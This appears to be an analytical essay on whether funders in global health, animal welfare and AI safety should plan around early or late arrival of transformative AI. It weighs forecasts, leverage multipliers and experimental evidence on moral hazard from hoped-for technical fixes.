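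The argument that AI will solve other problems anyway largely doesn't apply to work that helps people quickly. A bednet can protect a child this year, before advanced AI is likely to arrive. Someone at the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets, wrote in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that AGI timelines don't matter to the job from day to day. The work consists of making net distributions more efficient and transparent, and AGI can't help with that yet.

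Bednets also show why we shouldn't assume that somebody will apply a solution once it exists. They work and are cheap, but somebody still has to pay for them. Before 2025, the US government spent roughly $12 billion to $15 billion a year on global health aid, according to GiveWell, and the cuts the government announced early that year threatened to leave enormous funding gaps. An AI-designed malaria vaccine would need funders too. AI might make the world rich enough that funding is no longer a problem, but the United States was already rich when it made the cuts, so more wealth may not be enough.

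Some people leave out late arrival even when they state its probability. In a discussion of *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, one person considered why anyone would work on causes such as global health given, say, a 50% chance of AGI soon. They suggested that this work might build up the effective altruism movement, or that nothing could be done about AGI anyway, and found both reasons shaky. They didn't mention the simplest reason, which is the other 50%. (They may have thought that work on AI does far more good when AI is close, but that is a different argument.)

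### Farm animals

In August 2025, Patel opened his interview with Lewis Bollard, who directs Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, by asking whether Bollard was trying to make conditions more tolerable for ten years until AGI solved the problem. The usual proposed solution is cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising animals. Bollard thinks AI might make it practical, but says advocates would still have to persuade people to eat it and politicians not to ban it. He also points out that ending factory farming even a few decades earlier would spare hundreds of billions of animals. For a cause like this, most of what is at stake may be the harm that can be prevented before AI arrives.

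*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* is a reply to people who think AI will end factory farming. It argues that shoppers probably wouldn't switch to cultivated meat even if it cost no more than ordinary meat. Many people want their food, especially meat, to be natural, and AI could strengthen that preference as easily as weaken it.

A reader of *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* objected that analyses of this kind change the technology and hold everything else fixed. If AI is better than most people at everything, nearly everyone could be out of work, and the politics of meat would be hard to predict. The writer conceded that most of the conclusions would fail if superintelligence came shortly after AGI. This is a good objection to confident predictions that people will reject cultivated meat, and equally to confident predictions that they will accept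 it, so it is a reason to be unsure of $s$, not to set it at zero.

AI could also make things worse, a possibility that people overlook when they argue that it will solve the problem anyway. In *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming*, Bollard explains that farmers can push animals' bodies only so far, and that AI could find ways to push them further without killing them. He also worries that AI could lock in present moral values. If so, improving people's attitudes to animals before AI arrives would be worth more in an early world than it would be without AI, and $s$ could be greater than 100%.

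### Whether hope of a technical fix weakens action now

People who expect a technical solution to a problem may put less effort into it today. Economists call a related effect *moral hazard*. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shop owner who takes less care to lock up at night because he is well insured against theft. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate change, where researchers have worried that hopes of removing carbon dioxide or blocking sunlight would reduce support for cutting emissions.

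*The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 984 US adults, some of whom first read about ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Learning about certain methods made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened were less willing to support policies to cut emissions. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that the effect appeared across the political spectrum and was strongest among conservatives. Reading about mass reforestation didn't reduce support, possibly because it seemed more natural or too small to solve the problem.

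This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the effect was indirect. The researchers randomly chose who read about carbon removal but couldn't choose who felt threatened, so some of the link between feeling threatened and supporting climate policy could have other causes, such as political loyalties.

The researcher Kim Wolske worried that people would keep burning fossil fuels because they expected to remove the carbon later, even though the technology might never become practical. People make the same mistake when they rely on AI to arrive early.

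Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* describes two follow-ups by the same four researchers, who this time varied whether people also read about heat waves, floods and other effects of climate change. The results were mixed, but support for climate policy didn't fall. In *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods*, Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues (2025) followed people through a six-week course on carbon removal and found no significant change in their support for cutting emissions. But they could match before-and-after answers for only 29 people, and people who sign up for such a course already care about the climate.

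The strongest test concerned solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave 2,284 Americans three short texts on different topics to hide the study's focus on climate change. One of the texts was about solar geoengineering for one group, ordinary ways to cut emissions for a second, and racism for a third. Participants earned a little money by answering questions on the texts and could give it to climate charities. The researchers recorded these donations, clicks on climate petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to reduce emissions. Reading about solar geoengineering made no significant difference, and a further analysis found evidence against any effect large enough to matter.

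Two other large studies found similar results. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (2024), Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and found little effect on their support for an environmental charity, except when the messages were extreme. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) reports a similar survey experiment with 2,509 US residents. Those who read a balanced description of solar geoengineering supported emissions cuts as much as before, and became less confident that technology could solve the problem without them.

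These null results come mainly from studies that used balanced descriptions, which people who say AI will solve everything rarely give. In a 2019 experiment, however, Raimi and colleagues found lower support for cutting emissions among people who read a very optimistic account of solar geoengineering, which suggested that little else would be necessary. A more moderate account had no such effect. Schmidt's remarks, and much else that people hear about AI, are closer to the optimistic account.

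In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans good news, bad news or no news about AI's effect on the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, good news raised optimism about that effect by about 21 points. It also raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by about 15 points.

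In one study, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by about 4 points after good news, from an average of 42. The study's summary reports this as lower support, but the combined result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study didn't measure support for climate action in general. The good news was mostly about saving energy in buildings, which AI can already help with, so the result provides little evidence of how people react to the promise of a future cure or clean-energy breakthrough.

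*Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* also provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. In its survey, scientists who expected technology to largely solve the problems of climate change took fewer climate actions themselves. Their optimism may have made them less active, or they may have believed in a technical fix because they didn't want to change their habits.

Just hearing about a possible fix seems unlikely to make most people give up on present action. A strong belief that the fix is coming may well have that effect, but experiments with short texts can't easily create such a belief. A funder who has followed AI for years and expects it to cure most diseases by 2032 holds a much stronger belief than any of these participants did after reading a few paragraphs.

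### When waiting is the right decision

Sometimes it is sensible to leave a job for AI. Suppose a library wants to transcribe a large archive, and AI would cut the cost by 90% once it arrives. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, there was a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033. If the library waits until then, it can expect to save

$$0.63 \times 0.90 \approx 0.57$$

or 57% of today's cost. It should wait if the delay does less harm than that, and for documents in safe storage it almost certainly does. On Ord's forecast, with a one in five chance of arrival within five years, waiting five years would save only 18%. The library might still wait, but the case is much weaker if the paper is crumbling or a historian needs the records now.

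Work on malaria should not wait for AI, because children would die during the delay. Basic research on a rare disease is harder to judge. It may help few patients in the next ten years, and it may be the kind of work that AI speeds up most. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast could reasonably fund something else, provided she has considered the patients who would go without a cure if AI came late.

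An early catastrophe, whatever its cause, would also make a lot of work pointless. A planner who fears one should count that risk, as the formula does, but it is separate from the chance that AI will solve the problem. The risk reduces the value of a cure for lung disease even if AI would have been useless at finding one.

A funder can also choose the parts of a problem that AI would be slowest to solve. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* advises funders to ask what would hold their field back if research suddenly became very fast, and to fund more work on that. It gives the example of policy and regulatory work on meat alternatives, which becomes more valuable if AI will soon make cultivated meat cheap. This is good advice for part of a budget, but a funder who spent everything on such work would again be relying on AI arriving early, because permission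 to sell cultivated meat won't be worth much in 2045 if nobody has learned to make it cheaply.

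## The reasoned case for concentrating on early arrival

A funder who turns down a project for 2045 may have thought carefully about 2045. She may accept that AI could well arrive late and still believe that her money will do more good if it arrives early. *Leverage* is how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a given time, setting aside how likely that time is. The weight she should give each date is its probability times its leverage:

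$$w(t) = p(t) \times \ell(t)$$

Suppose a grantmaker gives late arrival a 60% chance but thinks effort does three times as much good if AI arrives early. Early arrival then gets a weight of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and late arrival gets 0.6, so she should give early arrival twice as much weight even though she thinks it is less likely. Her grants could look the same as those of someone who had forgotten about late arrival.

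### Why effort might do more good if AI comes early

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on Ord's essay, giving AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He agreed with Ord that forecasts should be broad, but he still thinks most people in the field, or at least most of its skilled labour, should focus on early arrival, partly because he thinks it is likely and that effort would make more difference in that case.

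The probabilities can change quickly. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that he had raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, and he called his guesses unstable (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). The arguments about leverage don't depend on those numbers.

One reason to concentrate on early arrival is that fewer people will have prepared if AI arrives early, so each of them matters more. Kokotajlo (2020) raised this possibility in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* His own forecast was getting earlier, and he asked whether he should systematically lean towards acting as if AI would come soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015) had already modelled this effect in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, comparing safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years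 with safety work for AI that arrives in the following 50.

Nobody knows how hard either problem is, so Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is all the work people will do before they need the answer. The value of a little extra work on early arrival, relative to late arrival, is

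$$\frac{v_{\text{soon}}}{v_{\text{later}}} = \frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{later}}}\times\frac{n_{\text{soon}}}{n_{\text{later}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{soon}}}$$

where $n$ is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. The median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely, but extra work on it was about 3.3 times as valuable.

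He then assumed the opposite, that work done now attracts more work and the total keeps growing exponentially. In that case, the value of today's effort depends on the percentage it adds to the work already done. The median guess was that people had done three times as much work on the later problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival.

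The individual guesses varied widely. For the first model, work on early arrival is worth 0.12 times as much as work on late arrival if we multiply the lowest guesses, and 153 times as much if we multiply the highest.

The argument from neglect also weakens as people act on it. If planned work for early arrival grows sixfold while planned work for late arrival stays the same, the advantage of early-arrival work in the first model falls to a sixth of what it was. Coefficient Giving's AI funding is on track to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, though much of it pays for work that would also help if AI came late.

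Greenblatt also argues that early arrival is riskier, and that most work does more good where the risk is higher. Whether the second claim holds depends on how high the risk is. If a given effort always improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by the same percentage, the reduction in risk is proportional to $c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the chance of catastrophe, and is largest when $c$ is 50%. If the risk is 50% with early arrival and 10% with late arrival, effort does about 2.8 times as much good in the early case. If the risks are 95% and 50%, it does only about a fifth as much. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists both possibilities. An optimist may think most of the danger comes from unusually early arrival, while a pessimist may think only late arrival leaves much chance of avoiding catastrophe.

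Planners also know more about the conditions of early arrival. They can already name the companies that would probably build advanced AI if it came by 2028, the methods those companies would probably use and many of the politicians who would be in office. Greenblatt adds that people find it easier to think practically about something close. This helps people design projects, but knowing who will build AI next year is not much use if there is no time to influence them.

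### Whether work for early arrival carries over

Greenblatt expects that work aimed at early arrival will still be quite useful if AI comes late, and will rarely do much harm. He thinks work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. For example, research on supervising AI systems or a law on AI testing could still help if AI arrives in 2040, but recruiting school students will do very little if it arrives in 2028.

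To see how much this matters, suppose that early-aimed work keeps a share $a$ of its value if AI is late, and late-aimed work keeps a share $b$ if AI is early. Let $k$ be the leverage of early arrival divided by that of late arrival. Early-aimed work is the better choice when

$$k > \frac{P(\text{late})}{P(\text{early})}\times\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

If early and late arrival are equally likely and nothing carries over, $k$ has to be more than 1 for early-aimed work to be the better choice. If $a$ is 50% and $b$ is 20%, $k$ only has to be more than about 0.63, so early-aimed work is better even if effort does somewhat less good when AI is early. If $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 50%, $k$ has to be more than 1.6.

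Nobody seems to have measured these shares, and there are reasons to doubt that $a$ is always larger. Safety research on today's AI methods could be useless if other methods replace them before 2040. One reader also doubted that work for early arrival does little harm, because companies such as Anthropic have used the prospect of early AI to justify advancing the technology themselves. Some slow work also carries over well in the other direction. For example, a person halfway through a public policy degree can leave and take a job if AI suddenly looks close.

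A related argument is that people can prepare for late arrival later, but can't go back and prepare for early arrival. A writer weighing the value of student outreach imagined a fixed group of 500 people who think AI will arrive in either ten or twenty years, with equal probability. They could all spend the first ten years preparing for the earlier date and, if AI didn't arrive, the next ten preparing for the later one. Each date would get 5,000 person-years of work, even though nobody would have thought about the later date for the first decade. The plan works only if ten years is long enough for all the preparation needed for the later date.

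### How much leverage early arrival needs

Early dates get more weight than late ones whenever $k$ is greater than $P(\text{late})/P(\text{early})$. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, that takes a $k$ of only 0.32. But late dates can get less weight than early ones and still matter a lot, so a planner who ignores them needs a much larger $k$. If $q$ is the chance of late arrival, its share of the total weight is

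$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)k}$$

The table shows how large $k$ has to be for that share to fall to a given level.

| Chance of late arrival | Late share of 50% | Late share of 5% | Late share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.1 | 11 |
| 24% (Kokotajlo, March 2026) | 0.32 | 6 | 31 |
| 50% (roughly Ord) | 1 | 19 | 99 |
| 80% | 4 | 76 | 396 |

Someone with Kokotajlo's forecast can reasonably give late arrival 5% of the weight if effort does six times as much good in the early case. Someone with Ord's forecast would need it to do 19 times as much good. Cotton-Barratt's median inputs imply a $k$ of 15 in his first model and 3 in his second, so estimates in this range aren't absurd. However, he set the line between early and late arrival 20 years away.

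Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's newsletter, applies the same method to a career decision. The writer starts with rough figures for when the most important decisions about AI will happen, since many of them could come years before or after any particular milestone. Greenblatt had endorsed these figures in conversation. The writer then multiplies them by leverage, set at 3 for years before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036 and 1/3 for later years.

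| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The person in the example is considering a master's degree that would take all of 2027 and 2028 and make her 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036. Before adjusting for leverage, she gives up 15 points of impact and gains 40% of 45, or 18, so the degree is slightly better. After the adjustment, she gives up 3 × 15 = 45 points to gain the same 18, so the degree would have to double her effectiveness to break even.

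Her decision changes once the early multiplier passes 1.2, and the evidence for a multiplier of 3 is thin. Multiplier adapted its multipliers from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and warns that "quite possibly these are totally wrong". It also says that the AI safety field's actual division of effort is probably not far from the weighted figures.

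### What an early success is worth

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that the usual case for concentrating on early arrival leaves out how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Progress afterwards is fast, and governments have had little time to prepare.
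- By the end of 2035, China could be ahead, and society has had most of a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's.
- By the end of 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, and people concerned about safety have had almost 20 more years to learn and gather resources.

Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways to do good:

$$\text{takeover impact} = \text{cut in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future without takeover}$$

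$$\text{trajectory impact} = \text{rise in that value} \times \text{chance of avoiding takeover}$$

Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a dictator would control the world anyway, and making society fairer or wiser is worth less if AI is likely to take over regardless.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of the future without takeover by guessing four probabilities for each date and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on things having gone well in the rows above it. The table gives Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

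| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 16.0% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| **Product** | **0.21, 0.044** | **0.27, 0.068** | **0.16, 0.042** |

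Forethought reports that the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it comes in 2045. The upper figure for 2045 seems to contain an arithmetic error, because Taylor's four probabilities multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 printed in the note. Correcting this lowers her estimate of the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

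Taylor and MacAskill think 2027 does worse mainly because very few people are more likely to end up holding power, and 2045 does worse mainly because authoritarian countries would have more influence. But the first two rows alone make 2035 only about 4% to 6% better than 2027. Nearly all the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, where the estimates are hardest to check. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his figures for reflection. Both say that 2027 could easily have come first with a slightly different model, or if they had done the same exercise on another day.

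Their estimates still provide a useful threshold for someone trying to prevent takeover. Leaving aside how likely each date is, she should favour planning for arrival in 2027 over 2035 if she can reduce the risk at least 30% to 50% more in the earlier case. For example, if she could reduce it by one percentage point in 2035, she would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027, or by about 2.6 to 3 points if she thinks 2035 is twice as likely.

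Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet the threshold. They advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organisations have hired and trained people. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large amounts of research by AI systems that people can still control.

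They tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future in other ways focus on later dates, such as 2045. They expect a better chance of avoiding takeover by then, and aren't sure whether improving the future would be easier or harder. Greenblatt said he had most sympathy for this counterargument. He doubted that a large share of the work should have this aim, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late, but he was very uncertain.

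### Where the argument stops

All of these estimates concern work on AI's own risks. The threefold multiplier doesn't apply to a malaria funder's work, because malaria doesn't become more dangerous or more neglected if AI arrives in 2028. Early arrival may instead reduce the value of her work by making it unnecessary. In the earlier example, a cure pays off in January 2033 and keeps 30% of its value if AI comes first. Early arrival has a 63% chance but contributes only 0.63 × 0.30 ≈ 0.19 to the project's value, while late arrival contributes 0.37. About two-thirds of the value therefore comes from the less likely case. She would be wrong to give early dates extra weight because AI safety specialists do, even if they are right to do so in their own work.

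The argument is also weaker for work that people can't postpone. Taylor and MacAskill put the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year. If a new field grew at those rates, starting it six years later would leave it 44% to 74% smaller at any later date while the growth lasted. Funders could replace some of the lost growth with money, but they can't buy six years of experience or trust. Taylor and MacAskill give the example of building an AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time and matter most if AI came late.

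This weakens the argument that people can prepare for late arrival later. According to Cotton-Barratt, the considerations in Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* mostly favour setting a direction and building a field early, and leaving more of the direct work until later. If so, the most urgent preparation for 2045 is the work that takes a long time, such as building a field.

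A planner can also use the argument from leverage to defend a decision she has already made. She might first reject a ten-year project because AI "will be here by 2030", then cite neglect and risk when a colleague objects. Few people can prove her wrong, because the multipliers are so uncertain. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one researcher's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He also thought people were more likely to neglect early arrival, because preparing for it would probably look like a waste of time and people hate to look silly. In some groups, social pressure may now favor planning for early arrival, but the multipliers are no easier to check.

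### How to tell a reasoned tilt from median fixation

A colleague could ask the funder how good a slow project would have to be for her to support it. If she accepts Kokotajlo's March forecast and a threefold multiplier, a project that helps only if AI is late has to be about $0.76 \times 3 / 0.24 = 9.5$ times as good as a typical late-arrival project to match a typical early-arrival project. That is a demanding standard, even though Ord thinks it isn't uncommon for a person's best option to be several times better than the second best. Someone fixated on the median date couldn't give a number, because she thinks the project will be too late however good it is.

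The dates a funder prepares for are also evidence of whether she is concentrating on early arrival. The arguments from neglect and familiarity favour the earliest dates on which she can still act, which are usually before her median. In the master's example, the years before 2029 get 44% of the weight, although the forecast's median is 2031. A funder who says she is concentrating on early arrival but supports nothing that would be ready before 2030 is probably planning around the median.

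How far a planner tilts toward early arrival should also depend on the work and on who is doing it. A researcher, a student and a malaria charity have different leverage, so they shouldn't all plan around the same date. Delaney suggests that people already at leading AI companies or in key government jobs should focus on very early arrival, and school students on later arrival, even if they all share the same forecast. Greenblatt argues for focusing on early arrival, but he has also argued that funders support too little community building, which often takes years to produce results.

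The most convincing evidence would be a record she made, before reading any proposals, of her forecast, her multiplier for each period, her reasons, and what would change them. If neglect is her main reason, for instance, her multiplier should fall as more people prepare for early arrival. A colleague could then use her numbers to score the slow projects she rejected and see how many should have passed.
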